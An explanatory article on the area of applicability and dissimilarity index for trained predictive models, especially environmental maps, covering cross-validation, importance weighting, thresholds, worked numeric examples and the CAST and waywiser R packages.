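# Area of applicability: estimating where a trained predictive model can be trusted

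## Why a predictive model needs a stated area of applicability

The area of applicability of a predictive model is the set of new inputs for which a user can still expect the model's tested error to hold. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma of the University of Münster proposed the term and a way to calculate the area in 2020, for models that produce maps of the environment. The underlying problem affects predictive models generally, because people test a model on data much like its training data and then use it on inputs that may be very different.

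*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) uses a map of plant species counts in South America as an example. Botanists have counted the species in vegetation plots, but the plots are few and clustered, with large unsampled areas between them. Climate and elevation data, however, cover the whole continent. The researchers trained a model to predict species counts from climate and elevation at the plots, then applied it to every cell in a grid over South America. The resulting map is complete, and a cell beside a plot looks no different on it from a cell far from any plot.

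Linnenbrink, Nowosad and colleagues (2026), in *STeMP*, wrote up a version of the same example as a typical research paper would. They reported an R² of 0.7 (the share of the variation in species counts that the predictions account for) and recommended the map to planning authorities. They then explained why 0.7 probably overstates the map's accuracy across the whole continent.

### What the tested error measures

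Climate and elevation are the predictors here, the input variables the model uses to predict the number of species. With two predictors, such as temperature and rainfall, each location is a point on a graph with one predictor on each axis. Each further predictor adds an axis, and the space these axes define is called predictor space. It can't be drawn with more than three axes, but distances between points work the same way. The training data are the points for which the researchers also know the number of species.

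Modellers usually estimate how wrong the model will be elsewhere by cross-validation. They divide the training data into parts called folds, train the model on all folds but one, predict the outcomes in the fold left out, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. A common summary of the errors is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If a model misses by 2, 2 and 8 species at three plots, the squared errors are 4, 4 and 64, their average is 24, and the RMSE is about 4.9 species. The RMSE is a typical size of error in the units of the outcome, but none of the three plots has an error of that size.

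A validation score describes how well a model predicts inputs like those in the test. When modellers assign clustered plots to folds at random, a held-out plot nearly always has close neighbours in the training data, so it is easy to predict. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and colleagues doubt their own score of 0.7 for this reason. Holding out whole regions at a time makes the test harder and lowers the scores. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a global map of nematodes (tiny soil worms) for which R² was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatially separate ones. For a global map of a leaf trait, R² fell from 0.62 to 0.30. Either score may be fair for part of the map, the higher one for cells close to the samples and the lower one for cells further away.

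Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer used a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin in which they knew the true value everywhere. They placed the samples in one region and had the model predict another. Even the cross-validation methods that keep test and training points far apart underestimated the error, because no way of dividing the training data can recreate conditions that the data do not contain.

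A single figure also averages over everything it covers. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, object that one number for a world map does not show the differences between continents and climate zones, so it has little value for someone interested in a particular region.

A model can make predictions far outside its training data without any warning. The South American map comes from a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether annual rainfall exceeds 1,800 mm, and returns the average outcome of the training points that end up on the same branch. Suppose the wettest training plot receives 2,500 mm a year. A site with 6,000 mm falls on the same side of every rainfall question as that plot. With the other predictors equal, the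 forest therefore returns the same number for 2,500, 4,000 and 6,000 mm, however the plants respond to the extra rain. A linear regression would continue along its straight line instead, which may be no better, since it has no data there either. The usual uncertainty range, taken from the spread among the trees, doesn't help. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) shows that this range keeps a constant width beyond the data.

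### Distance on the map and distance in predictor space

Distance from the training data is measured more directly in predictor space than in kilometres, because how well a model can predict at a location depends on the predictor values there. Geographic distance often works as a substitute, since neighbouring places tend to have similar climates and soils. But a high mountain range next to the lowland where all the samples were collected can differ from it in almost every predictor, while a valley on the other side of the continent may closely match a training plot.

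A single spot can move in and out of a model's area of applicability over time. TERN, Australia's Terrestrial Ecosystem Research Network, distributes files on the area of applicability of a model that estimates vegetation cover across the country, which researchers trained on about 4,000 field observations from 1997 to 2018. The files give seasonal frequencies for 2014 to 2024, because the same paddock can be inside the area in one season and outside it in another. This happens because the model bases its predictions on how the paddock looks from space, which changes.

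It is also not enough to check that each predictor stays within the range of the training data. Training plots in cold, dry places and warm, wet ones may together cover every temperature and rainfall on the continent but include nowhere warm and dry. A warm, dry cell then lies in a gap in the middle of the data. Meyer and Pebesma criticized earlier maps of extrapolation because most used only the minimum and maximum of each predictor, or the outer hull of the data, and so missed such gaps.

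Geographic distance from the training data still has some value as a warning. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer point out that when a model lacks an important predictor, a distant region can resemble the training data in predictor space even though different relationships apply there. Statisticians distinguish such a changed relationship, also called concept shift, from covariate shift, such as an unfamiliar climate. Covariate shift changes the distribution of the predictors, P(x), but not the relation between predictors and outcome, P(y | x). Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the same input leads to a different outcome than it did in the training data.

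Suppose a model that predicts species numbers from temperature, rainfall and elevation is trained mostly on lowland plots, then applied to a map with many highland cells. If these predictors affect species numbers in the same way everywhere, the problem is pure covariate shift, and adding highland samples would fix it. Now suppose two valleys have identical climate and elevation, but cattle have grazed one of them for centuries. Because the model doesn't include grazing, it predicts the same number of species for both. If all its training plots are in ungrazed valleys, its prediction for the grazed valley may be badly wrong, even though the distance between the two valleys in predictor space is zero.

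A measure of distance between inputs can therefore detect covariate shift when the shift moves new inputs away from the training data, but it cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. It can also miss covariate shift when new inputs stay close to the training data. For example, a map may have a larger share of hard-to-predict places than the training data did, which raises the average error even if every cell is close to some training point.

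### The definition, and what it promises

The preprint *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) defines the area of applicability as the part of the map where the model's cross-validation error holds "on average". The 2021 journal version explains this by adding that it is also the area where the training data enabled the model to learn about relationships. To find this area, Meyer and Pebesma measure how far each new input lies from its nearest training point in predictor space, giving more weight to the predictors the model relies on most. They then compare this distance with those found during cross-validation. An input farther away than those counts as outside the area.

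The definition concerns average error, so an RMSE of 10 species inside the area is compatible with an error of 1 species in one cell and 30 in the next. For cells inside the area, the modeller has some grounds for stating the typical error, but the prediction for any particular cell may still be poor. Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee, because an influence missing from the predictors is also missing from the distance calculation, and because some environments inside the area may have very few training points. A prediction outside the area may happen to be accurate, but the modeller has no relevant test of its accuracy.

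An area of applicability is specific to one error estimate. A lenient cross-validation yields a small error that holds only close to the data, while a more demanding one yields a larger error that holds over a wider area. Reporting the smaller error with the wider area would understate the model's error farther from the data.

The word "area" comes from mapping, but the distance can be computed without coordinates, using only a table of predictor values and a trained model from which each predictor's importance can be measured. Meyer and Pebesma expected the method to work on non-spatial data too, but called for studies to confirm this. Most uses are still maps. For example, *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) examines how far a forest model applies across the Carpathian mountains outside its study area. *Watching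 Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates maritime trade from satellite images, instead computes the dissimilarity for individual ports. Its model is trained on ports in the United States and applied to 35 Russian ports. None of the Russian ports exceeds the largest dissimilarity found within the American data, though 33 of them fall in the top quarter of that range.

### Origins in chemistry and in a quarrel over world maps

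Chemists were the first to have the idea of stating where a predictive model applies. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a property of a substance, such as its toxicity, from its chemical structure. A model built on one family of compounds may be useless for another, and chemists call the inputs on which they consider its predictions reliable its applicability domain. In November 2004, the chemicals bodies of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for models that regulators might use. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". The others are that it should have a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

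Experience then showed that a valid model can still produce an unacceptable prediction. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023; second edition 2024) therefore added principles for single predictions, one of which is that the substance must lie within the model's domain. If it clearly does not, assessors should take the prediction no further without a valid justification, for instance that the experiment cannot be done and the regulator still needs a number. For substances near the boundary, they should judge reliability separately. The framework lets the developer choose how to draw the boundary. Because a narrower domain generally makes a model's performance look better, it calls for performance to be measured inside the domain the developer has declared.

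Ecology had no such rule when machine learning made world maps easy to produce. In 2019 alone, researchers published global maps of soil nematodes and of where new forest could grow. The reported accuracy was impressive, but specialists who knew individual regions often did not believe the maps, and the forest map in particular drew a series of published objections. Meyer and Pebesma wrote their preprint in response to this loss of confidence. They noted that the nematode map gives values for central Africa and north-east Asia, although it had no training data from either region. Its makers had left out Antarctica, presumably because any expert can see that the model does not apply there. Other gaps are harder to spot by eye, especially unusual combinations of ordinary conditions. The preprint proposed finding them by calculation, an idea it borrowed openly from the chemists' domain of applicability.

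Part of the dispute concerned how to test such maps. Some researchers blamed random cross-validation for the inflated figures and wanted spatially separate folds. Others replied that separate folds can make a map look worse than it is, and that only a proper random sample of the mapped area can establish its accuracy. Meyer and Pebesma argued in 2022 that no one can assess the quality of predictions where conditions differ strongly from anything in the training data, and that a global map should grey those areas out. They worried that readers would make local decisions from such a map, and that other models would use its predictions as input. The nematode and forest maps had used a modelled global soil map in this way, as though its values were measurements.

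Some of the map-makers disagreed. In *Ways forward for Machine Learning to make useful global environmental datasets*, Hengl, van den Hoogen and Routh (2022) defended extrapolation as often useful, comparing it to climate projections for fifty years ahead, which also can't be checked today. They argued that policymakers cannot wait for perfect data and learn more from a prediction with a realistic error estimate than from a blank cell. They would rather publish every cell, with one layer showing the uncertainty of each prediction and another showing how well the training data match the place. The two sides largely agree that the second layer is needed, but disagree about whether to delete the poorly matched cells or label them. Both options require a number for how much a cell differs from the training data.

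## The dissimilarity index, step by step

Meyer and Pebesma calculate the dissimilarity index (DI) of a new input by dividing the weighted distance to its nearest training point by the average distance between training points. Measured outcomes, such as species counts, affect the index only through the importance scores used as weights.

### The formulas

Raw predictors come in different units, so a difference of 500 mm of rain would swamp a difference of 5 °C. The modeller therefore starts by standardising. For each predictor j, subtract the training mean mⱼ and divide by the training standard deviation sⱼ:

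zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

The method standardizes new inputs with the training mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ. A standardized value of 2 therefore means two training standard deviations above the training mean, however wide the predictor's range on the map.

Next, multiply each standardised value by the predictor's importance wⱼ:

uⱼ = wⱼ zⱼ

The distance between two points a and b is then the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance over all p predictors:

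d(a, b) = √[(uₐ₁ − u_b₁)² + … + (uₐₚ − u_bₚ)²]

For a new input k, compute this distance to every training point and keep the smallest, dₖ. Finally, divide by d̄, the mean distance over all pairs of training points:

DIₖ = dₖ / d̄

Meyer and Pebesma use the nearest training point because a site in a gap in the middle of the data can have an unremarkable average distance to the training points, even though none of them is close. (If several training points are equally near, the index is no lower than if there is only one, which is why some variants count several neighbours.)

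A DI of 0 means that the input matches some training point on every predictor with a non-zero weight. The DI has no upper limit. A DI above 1 means that the input is further from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average. Most inputs are much closer than that. In Meyer and Pebesma's main example, a simulated map of Europe, the DI averaged 0.25 and reached 2.89. The threshold for the area of applicability comes from cross-validation and is not fixed at 1. In that example it was 0.64.

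Dividing by d̄ makes the index easier to read and to compare between models. It doesn't change which inputs fall inside the area, as long as the modeller also divides the distances used to set the threshold by d̄.

### Three training points and two new ones

This example uses three training plots and two predictors, mean temperature and annual rainfall. Plot A has 15 °C and 1,500 mm, B has 20 °C and 2,000 mm, and C has 25 °C and 1,000 mm. The means are 20 °C and 1,500 mm, and the standard deviations are 5 °C and 500 mm. Standardised, the plots become A(−1, 0), B(0, 1) and C(1, −1).

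Suppose the model relies three times as much on temperature as on rainfall, so the weights are 3 and 1. The points move to A(−3, 0), B(0, 1) and C(3, −1). The distances are now √10 ≈ 3.16 from A to B, √37 ≈ 6.08 from A to C, and √13 ≈ 3.61 from B to C, with a mean of about 4.28.

We can now calculate the DI of two new sites, P and Q. P is hot, with 30 °C and 1,500 mm, which becomes (2, 0) after standardising and (6, 0) after weighting. Its nearest training point is C, at a distance of √10 ≈ 3.16, so its DI is 3.16 / 4.28 ≈ 0.74. Q is wet, with 20 °C and 3,000 mm, which becomes (0, 3) after standardising and does not change with weighting. Its nearest training point is B, at a distance of 2, so its DI is 2 / 4.28 ≈ 0.47.

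Without weights, P has a DI of 0.72 and Q has 1.02, so the order reverses. Q's distance to B is 2 with or without weights, because the two sites differ only in rainfall. But weighting more than doubles the average distance between training plots, which lowers Q's DI. P's DI hardly changes, because its distance to the nearest training plot grows by about the same factor as the average.

Only the ratio between the weights affects the DI. Weights of 30 and 10 would give the same DI as 3 and 1, because the factor of ten appears in both dₖ and d̄ and cancels. Some software changes the ratio by shifting the importance scores so that the lowest becomes zero, which would turn 3 and 1 into 2 and 0 and remove rainfall from the distance. Meyer and Pebesma use the unscaled scores.

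Because the distance formula squares the differences, a weight of 3 makes temperature count nine times as much as rainfall in the squared distance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which works with lists of numbers that neural networks compute for each place on Earth, instead multiplies each value by the square root of its weight. In the example, this milder weighting gives P and Q exactly the same DI.

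| Multipliers (temperature, rainfall) | Mean training distance | P: nearest distance | P: DI | Q: nearest distance | Q: DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1.96 | 1.41 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| √3, 1 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| 3, 1 | 4.28 | 3.16 | 0.74 | 2.00 | 0.47 |

### Where the importance scores come from

For random forests, Meyer and Pebesma use permutation importance. To remove the information in the temperature column, for example, the software shuffles it so that each plot receives another plot's temperature, and leaves the other columns unchanged. The trained model then predicts again, and the rise in mean squared error is the importance of temperature. The software restores the column and repeats this for the next predictor.

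Suppose the mean squared error is 100 with the data intact, 400 with temperature shuffled and 200 with rainfall shuffled. The importances are the increases, 300 and 100, which give the ratio of 3 to 1 used above. If the modeller had used RMSE instead, the error would have risen from 10 to 20 with temperature shuffled and to about 14.1 with rainfall shuffled, giving a ratio of about 2.4 to 1.

Other models have other scores. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Its usual score is "gain", the improvement in fit from all the splits that use a predictor. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* uses gain as the weights. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and takes the absolute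 value of each coefficient as the weight.

Some models have no importance score of their own, including the support vector machine, which appears as an example in the manual for CAST, Meyer's package for the programming language R. CAST gets its scores from caret, a general R package for training models. When a model type doesn't provide a score, the caret code in Debian's *varImp.train.R* scores each predictor by how closely it alone relates to the outcome. Such a weight describes the data, and the trained model may rely on quite different predictors.

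Shuffling a useless predictor sometimes lowers the error by chance, which gives the predictor a negative importance. CAST sets negative weights to 0, so the predictor drops out of the distance (source file *R/trainDI.R*; Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, 2024). If caret returns no usable scores, CAST sets every weight to 1 and displays a message. That message is worth checking for, because the unweighted index can rank sites quite differently, as P and Q show.

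Meyer and Pebesma suggest that experts could also set the weights before any modelling, so that researchers can use the index to choose where to collect their first samples.

### How much weighting helps

Weighting makes sense because an unusual soil colour, for example, is no reason to distrust the model's predictions if soil colour has no influence on them. Weighting also helps when there are many predictors, because distances in a space with many axes tend to become alike, so the nearest point is hardly nearer than the rest (part of the curse of dimensionality). Shrinking the unimportant axes leaves fewer that contribute much to the distance.

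Meyer and Pebesma tested this on one simulated case. They calculated an artificial outcome for all of Europe from six climate variables, so they knew the true value in every cell. They trained a random forest on 50 randomly placed points, with 19 climate variables as predictors, including those six. The permutation importances ranged from 1.5 to 12. The correlation between the DI and the true absolute error across the map was r = 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without.

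This is an improvement, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one outcome and one set of 50 points, chosen from 972 simulations, and they did not report the same comparison for the others. The set-up also suits weighting, since 13 of the 19 predictors played no direct part in producing the outcome. The model was unusually good, with a cross-validation R² of 0.95, so a large part of its remaining error came from unfamiliar climates. The unweighted index also did reasonably well, which suggests that most of the signal here came from distance itself rather than the weights.

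Meyer and Pebesma concede that the weighting "lacks a formal statistical argument". The definition of permutation importance does not imply that a standardised predictor should be multiplied by its importance rather than, for example, by the square root of its importance. They also accept that different importance methods will produce different areas of applicability, and recommend the method considered most accurate for the model.

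Weighting also makes the distance specific to one model, so a site can be unfamiliar for one model but not for another trained on the same plots. This is intended for an area of applicability, but it is a drawback for anyone who needs one measure for many models. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026), which proposes reweighting cross-validation errors to match the area where a model will be used, raises this objection to local point density, a count of nearby training points that uses the same weights.

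### Correlated predictors

Environmental predictors contain a lot of overlapping information. For example, the 19 climate variables in the simulation include both the maximum temperature of the warmest month and the mean temperature of the warmest quarter. A random forest can use either, so the two tend to split the importance that one would have had alone.

Sharing importance between columns changes the distance even when it doesn't change the predictions. Suppose temperature has a weight of 3, so a difference of one standard deviation adds 3² = 9 to the squared distance. If an exact copy of the column is added and the importance splits evenly, each column has a weight of 1.5, and the same difference adds 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. Temperature's contribution is halved, although the model depends on temperature as much as before. With ten identical columns, the contribution would be a tenth of the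 original.

The two copies' importance scores may not add up to the original score. When the software shuffles one copy, the forest can still use the temperature values in the other, so the error rises little and both copies can score low. If a predictor's weight is too low, the index can stay low despite a real difference in that predictor.

Leaving out the weights causes the opposite error, because two copies of temperature then count twice. The square-root version avoids both problems if the copies' importances add up to the original importance. One column with importance 3 adds 3 to the squared distance, and two columns with importance 1.5 each also add 3. If the importance doesn't split this way, the simple remedy is to remove near-duplicates before training.

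### Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance

CAST offers another distance that takes correlation into account directly. The Mahalanobis distance is

d(a, b) = √[(a − b)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − b)]

where S is the covariance matrix of the training data, a table of how much each predictor varies and how the predictors vary together. If hot training plots are usually dry, a site that is both hotter and drier than a plot counts as closer to it than one that is hotter and wetter by the same amounts. Two highly correlated predictors no longer count as two separate pieces of evidence.

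Choosing the Mahalanobis distance in the package turns off importance weighting, except for predictors with a weight of exactly zero. This happens because *R/trainDI.R* computes S after multiplying the predictors by their weights. Tripling the temperature values also triples their standard deviation, which the Mahalanobis formula divides out, so any non-zero weights cancel. In the three-point example, P has a Mahalanobis DI of 1.00 and Q has 1.15, with or without the weights.

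The package manual, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026), warns that only the Euclidean version has been tested and that the Mahalanobis version takes much longer. There seems to be little reason to choose the Mahalanobis version at present.

### Categories

Categorical predictors such as soil type or land cover have no natural distance between their values. Meyer and Pebesma convert each category into a dummy variable, a column that is 1 for plots in that category and 0 for the rest, and standardise these columns like any other predictor.

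Standardising gives rare categories more weight. If half the plots are on clay, the clay column has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the difference between clay and not clay is about 2 standardised units. If one plot in a hundred is on peat, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the difference is about 10 units. A plot on peat will look very far from nearly all the others, whether or not peat matters much for the outcome.

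In CAST, each dummy variable also receives the full weight of the original predictor, so a change from clay to peat counts fully in both the clay and peat columns. The code prints a warning that support for categories is still under development and that users should check the results carefully.

*A County-Level Similarity Network of Electric Vehicle Adoption* (2025) handles mixed data differently, though its aim is to compare counties, not to find an area of applicability. It uses the Gower distance, which divides each numerical difference by the predictor's range and counts a category as 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't. It also weights each predictor by its average permutation importance in the three best models. With this method, a mismatch on soil type would add the same amount to the distance no matter how rare the soil is.

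### Transforming a predictor

Modellers often take the logarithm of a skewed predictor such as rainfall. This makes practically no difference to a random forest, because each tree splits the plots by whether rainfall is above some value, and the plots with more than 1,000 mm are the same plots whose log rainfall exceeds log 1,000. (A cut between two training values may shift slightly, because the software usually places it halfway.) The DI, however, depends on the distances between values, which the logarithm changes.

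If we replace rainfall with its logarithm in the three-point example, standardise again and keep the weights of 3 and 1, Q's DI falls from 0.47 to 0.27, while P's rises slightly, from 0.74 to 0.75. The DIs change because equal ratios of rainfall are equal distances on a log scale. Going from 2,000 to 3,000 mm is now the same step as going from 1,000 to 1,500 mm, which the training data already contain. A site can therefore be outside the area on one scale and inside it on the other, even though the forest and its prediction are the same.

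Meyer and Pebesma list this among the open problems of their method. With a linear regression, the modeller can see which scale fits the data better, but a forest fits equally well on both, so the modeller has to judge on which scale equal differences are about equally important. For rainfall's effect on plants, the logarithm may well be the better choice, since another 500 mm matters more in a dry region than in a rainforest. Few modellers who report an area of applicability are likely to have considered the question, because nothing in the usual forest workflow prompts them to.

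### Computing cost

The calculation takes almost no time for a small study. The simulated map of Europe has 81,796 cells and the model has 50 training points, so comparing every cell with every training point requires calculating about 4 million distances. A map of Germany with cells 30 metres wide has about 400 million cells, so with 10,000 training points the same comparison requires about 4 trillion distances.

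Computing the mean training distance d̄ requires the distance between every pair of training points. That is about half a million distances for 1,000 points and 5 billion for 100,000.

Meyer and colleagues advise users with large maps to run the training part once, then process map tiles in parallel. One could also estimate d̄ from a random sample of pairs. Since the threshold uses the same d̄, an imprecise estimate would change the scale of the index but not the area of applicability.

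The index uses the model only for the weights, so recalculating it with new training data doesn't require retraining the model. A researcher deciding where to sample next can add hypothetical plots to the training table and see how much the area of applicability grows.

### How CAST and waywiser differ

The R package waywiser also computes the index, and Mahoney (2023) describes its version as working with any modelling framework. CAST reads the weights and folds from a caret model automatically, but users of other frameworks have to pass them in by hand. In waywiser, the user always supplies the importance scores, which can come from any method, and every predictor must have one. The package stops with an error if a predictor is not numeric, so users must create dummy variables beforehand. They also give each dummy variable its own score, which avoids repeating the full weight as CAST does.

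The packages also differ during cross-validation, when they compute a DI for each held-out training point to set the threshold. CAST standardises all the training data together and uses a single d̄, so the held-out points affect the scale used to measure their own distances. This data leakage can make held-out points look more similar to the rest than they should. To limit it, waywiser standardises the data separately for each fold, using only the points that remain in training, and calculates a separate d̄ from those points. For new inputs, it standardises the whole training set once and divides distances by the average of the separate d̄ values.

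If one fold contains all the hottest plots, the temperatures in the other folds have a smaller standard deviation than the full set. Dividing by that smaller value puts the hot plots further from the other plots, in standardised units, than they are in CAST.

Both descriptions of waywiser say the result is a slightly higher threshold, but they explain it differently. The manual on the website of rOpenSci, an organisation that reviews R packages, cites slightly higher values of d̄, while Mahoney's paper cites higher nearest distances dₖ. The paper's explanation makes more sense, because a larger d̄ on its own would lower the index. The difference is small and matters much less than the choice of weights.

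A third package, BORG, makes the weights optional. In the simulated example in BORG's *Area of Applicability and Extrapolation Detection*, adding them lowers the threshold from 0.911 to 0.675 on the same training data. A DI of 0.8 would be inside the area in the unweighted run and outside it in the weighted one, although a site's DI might also differ between the two runs. A function in CAST avoids some of this confusion by dividing the DI by its threshold. After that, a value above 1 means the input is outside the area, so a reader who finds a DI of 1.2 on a map needs to know whether the map's makers used this function.

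## Setting the boundary from cross-validation

Meyer and Pebesma derive the threshold for the area of applicability from cross-validation, because the cross-validation error only describes predictions over the distances tested. If every held-out plot had a training plot within a DI of 0.6, the test did not measure the error for cells with a DI of 1.5.

### The old rule and the current one

For each training point, the software finds the nearest training point in a different fold and divides the distance by d̄, the average distance between training points. Points in the same fold are excluded because the model that predicted the held-out point was not trained on them. This gives each training point a DI, and the threshold is a high value from that list.

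In their 2020 preprint, Meyer and Pebesma used the 0.95 quantile of the training DIs, the value that 95% of them do not exceed. They chose it by trying the quantiles 0.25, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 on 972 simulated prediction tasks and comparing the true error inside each resulting area with the cross-validation error. At 0.95, the average difference was 0.002. They recommended the 0.95 quantile with reservations because all the simulations had a similar design.

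The 2021 journal version replaced the quantile with the current rule, which sets the threshold at the largest training DI that is not an outlier. As in a box plot, an outlier is any DI above the 75th percentile of the training DIs plus 1.5 times the interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Suppose the two percentiles are 0.20 and 0.40, and the three largest DIs are 0.55, 0.62 and 0.95. The IQR is 0.20, so any DI above 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.70 is an outlier. This excludes 0.95, so the threshold is 0.62.

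Meyer and colleagues give this rule in the January 2025 manual for CAST version 1.0.3. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, December 2025) still describes it as the default. Mahoney describes the threshold slightly differently, as the outlier cut-off itself, which would be 0.70 in this example. A cell with a DI of 0.65 would be inside the area of applicability under Mahoney's description but outside it under the CAST rule, though few cells are likely to fall between the two thresholds.

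Removing outliers keeps a single unusual plot from enlarging the area. If one plot out of 200 is on a mountain top, its DI might be 3 while all the others are below 0.6. If the threshold were simply the maximum DI, every cell with a DI up to 3 would count as inside, even though only one test prediction had a DI above 0.6.

The effect of changing the rule depends on how the training DIs are distributed. The 0.95 quantile always leaves about one training point in twenty beyond the threshold. The outlier rule leaves only about one in 300 beyond its threshold if the DIs follow a bell curve, but nearly one in twenty if they follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a long tail. In the exponential case, the two rules give almost the same threshold. In Meyer and Pebesma's main example, the threshold was 0.59 with the quantile and 0.64 with the outlier rule. Anyone comparing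 published areas should still check which rule each study used, because some may have followed the preprint.

Thresholds from different models are not comparable. With more training points, the nearest one is usually closer, while the average distance between points hardly changes, so the threshold falls. In Mahoney's worldwide example, which has 8,000 training points and four predictors, the threshold is about 0.10. A DI of 0.3 would be outside the area of applicability there, but well inside it in Meyer and Pebesma's example, which has 50 training points.

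### Three plots and two thresholds

In the three-plot example, the weighted distances are 3.16 from A to B, 6.08 from A to C and 3.61 from B to C, with a mean of 4.28. Suppose we use leave-one-out cross-validation, where each plot is its own fold. A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, so both have a DI of 3.16 / 4.28 ≈ 0.74. C is nearest to B and has a DI of 3.61 / 4.28 ≈ 0.84. The outlier rule removes none of these values, so the threshold is the maximum, 0.84. The new sites P and Q, with DIs of 0.74 and 0.47, are both inside the area of applicability.

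A third new site, R, has a temperature of 34.5 °C and 1,500 mm of rain. These values become (2.9, 0) after standardising and (8.7, 0) after weighting. The nearest plot is C, at a distance of √(5.7² + 1²) ≈ 5.79, which gives a DI of 1.35, so R is outside the area of applicability.

If A and B share a fold, the model that predicts them is trained only on C. A's DI and the threshold both rise to 6.08 / 4.28 ≈ 1.42, which puts R inside the area of applicability.

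| Folds | DI of A | DI of B | DI of C | Threshold | Site R (DI 1.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 | outside |
| A and B together, C separate | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.42 | inside |

R is the same site in both rows, and the final model can be the same too, because it trains on all three plots either way. Only the test differs. With A and B held out together, the model had to predict A from a plot even further away than C is from R. Predictions over such distances usually have larger errors, so the RMSE for the threshold of 1.42 will usually be larger than the RMSE for 0.84. Holding out points further from the training data therefore gives both a larger area and a larger stated error.

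Clustered sampling makes the effect much stronger. Suppose botanists had surveyed a second plot beside each of A, B and C, with an identical climate. If each of the six plots is its own fold, every held-out plot has a plot with the same climate in the training data, so all six training DIs and the threshold are 0. The cross-validation error would be very small, but it would apply only to sites with exactly the same climate as a training plot. P and Q would both be outside, although the model has more data than before. If each pair of neighbouring plots shares a fold instead, the threshold is 1.05, and P and Q are inside again, with DIs of 0.92 and 0.58.

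Meyer's CAST tutorial, *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*, shows a less extreme version on a simulated map of central Europe, with 15 clusters of five points each. With random folds, most of the map has a DI above the threshold. With whole clusters held out, the map's DIs are well within the range of the training DIs, but the cross-validation error is considerably larger.

Modellers who can accept a larger error can hold out larger parts of the data to get a wider area of applicability. They can't extend the area indefinitely, because the distances between folds can't exceed those within the training data. Larger folds also leave fewer points for training, so part of the increase in error may come from the smaller training set rather than from distance.

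The threshold and the error must come from the same folds. If a user gives CAST training data without folds, it measures each point's distance to the nearest other training point, as if every point were its own fold. With clustered data, the resulting area is far too small to pair with an error from spatial cross-validation. Modellers who used a separate test set instead of folds can supply it to waywiser, which then uses the distances from the test points to the training data in place of the cross-validation distances.

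### The 972 simulations

Meyer and Pebesma tested the rule on simulated maps, whose true values they knew. They reduced six climate variables to two principal components, the two summary axes that capture the most of the variables' joint variation. The outcome followed a bell curve along each axis, with a chosen peak position and width. Three positions and three widths for each axis gave 3⁴ = 81 outcomes. For each outcome, they placed 25, 50, 75 and 100 sampling points at random across Europe, three times at each sample size, which gave 81 × 4 × 3 = 972 tasks.

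For each task, Meyer and Pebesma trained a random forest of 500 trees on 19 climate variables, estimated its error with ten random folds, and predicted the whole map. They found that the true error inside the area of applicability matched the cross-validation error on average across the tasks. Outside it, the true error was much larger than the cross-validation error.

The preprint's version of this result is partly circular, because Meyer and Pebesma chose the 0.95 quantile to produce agreement in these same simulations. The journal version is better evidence, because the outlier rule is a standard convention with no setting tuned to the results. It is still not an independent test, since Meyer and Pebesma reused the simulations and already knew roughly how high a good threshold would be.

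The match is also between averages over many maps, so someone with a single map can't tell from it how far that map's error might be from the cross-validation estimate.

All 972 tasks also had similar features that favoured the method. The points were random, whereas real field data usually come in clusters. The outcome depended only on climate variables available to the model, so unfamiliar climates were a main source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between DI and error when the predictors explain the outcome poorly, because then the model also makes large errors in familiar conditions.

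### Two cases in detail

Meyer and Pebesma tested the weighting on one of the 972 tasks, which has 50 random points and an outcome between 0 and 1. They also made a clustered version with ten points around each of the 50 locations, 500 in total, and tested it both with random folds and by holding out whole clusters. The preprint and the journal version give slightly different results.

| Training points | Cross-validation | Version | Cross-validation RMSE | True RMSE inside | True RMSE outside |
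|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, random | random folds | 2020 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 50, random | random folds | 2021 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 500, clustered | random folds | 2020 | 0.021 | 0.024 | – |
| 500, clustered | random folds | 2021 | 0.019 | 0.022 | – |
| 500, clustered | whole clusters held out | 2020 | 0.039 | 0.043 | – |
| 500, clustered | whole clusters held out | 2021 | 0.036 | 0.046 | – |

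With 50 random points, the error outside the area was five to six times the error inside. In the journal version, predictions and true values had a correlation of 0.97 inside the area and none outside it. The RMSE was 0.07 inside, 0.44 outside and 0.10 for the whole map, which implies that roughly 3% of the map was outside. That small part, which includes places in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway, accounts for about half of the total squared error, so the threshold was very good at picking out the worst cells in this case.

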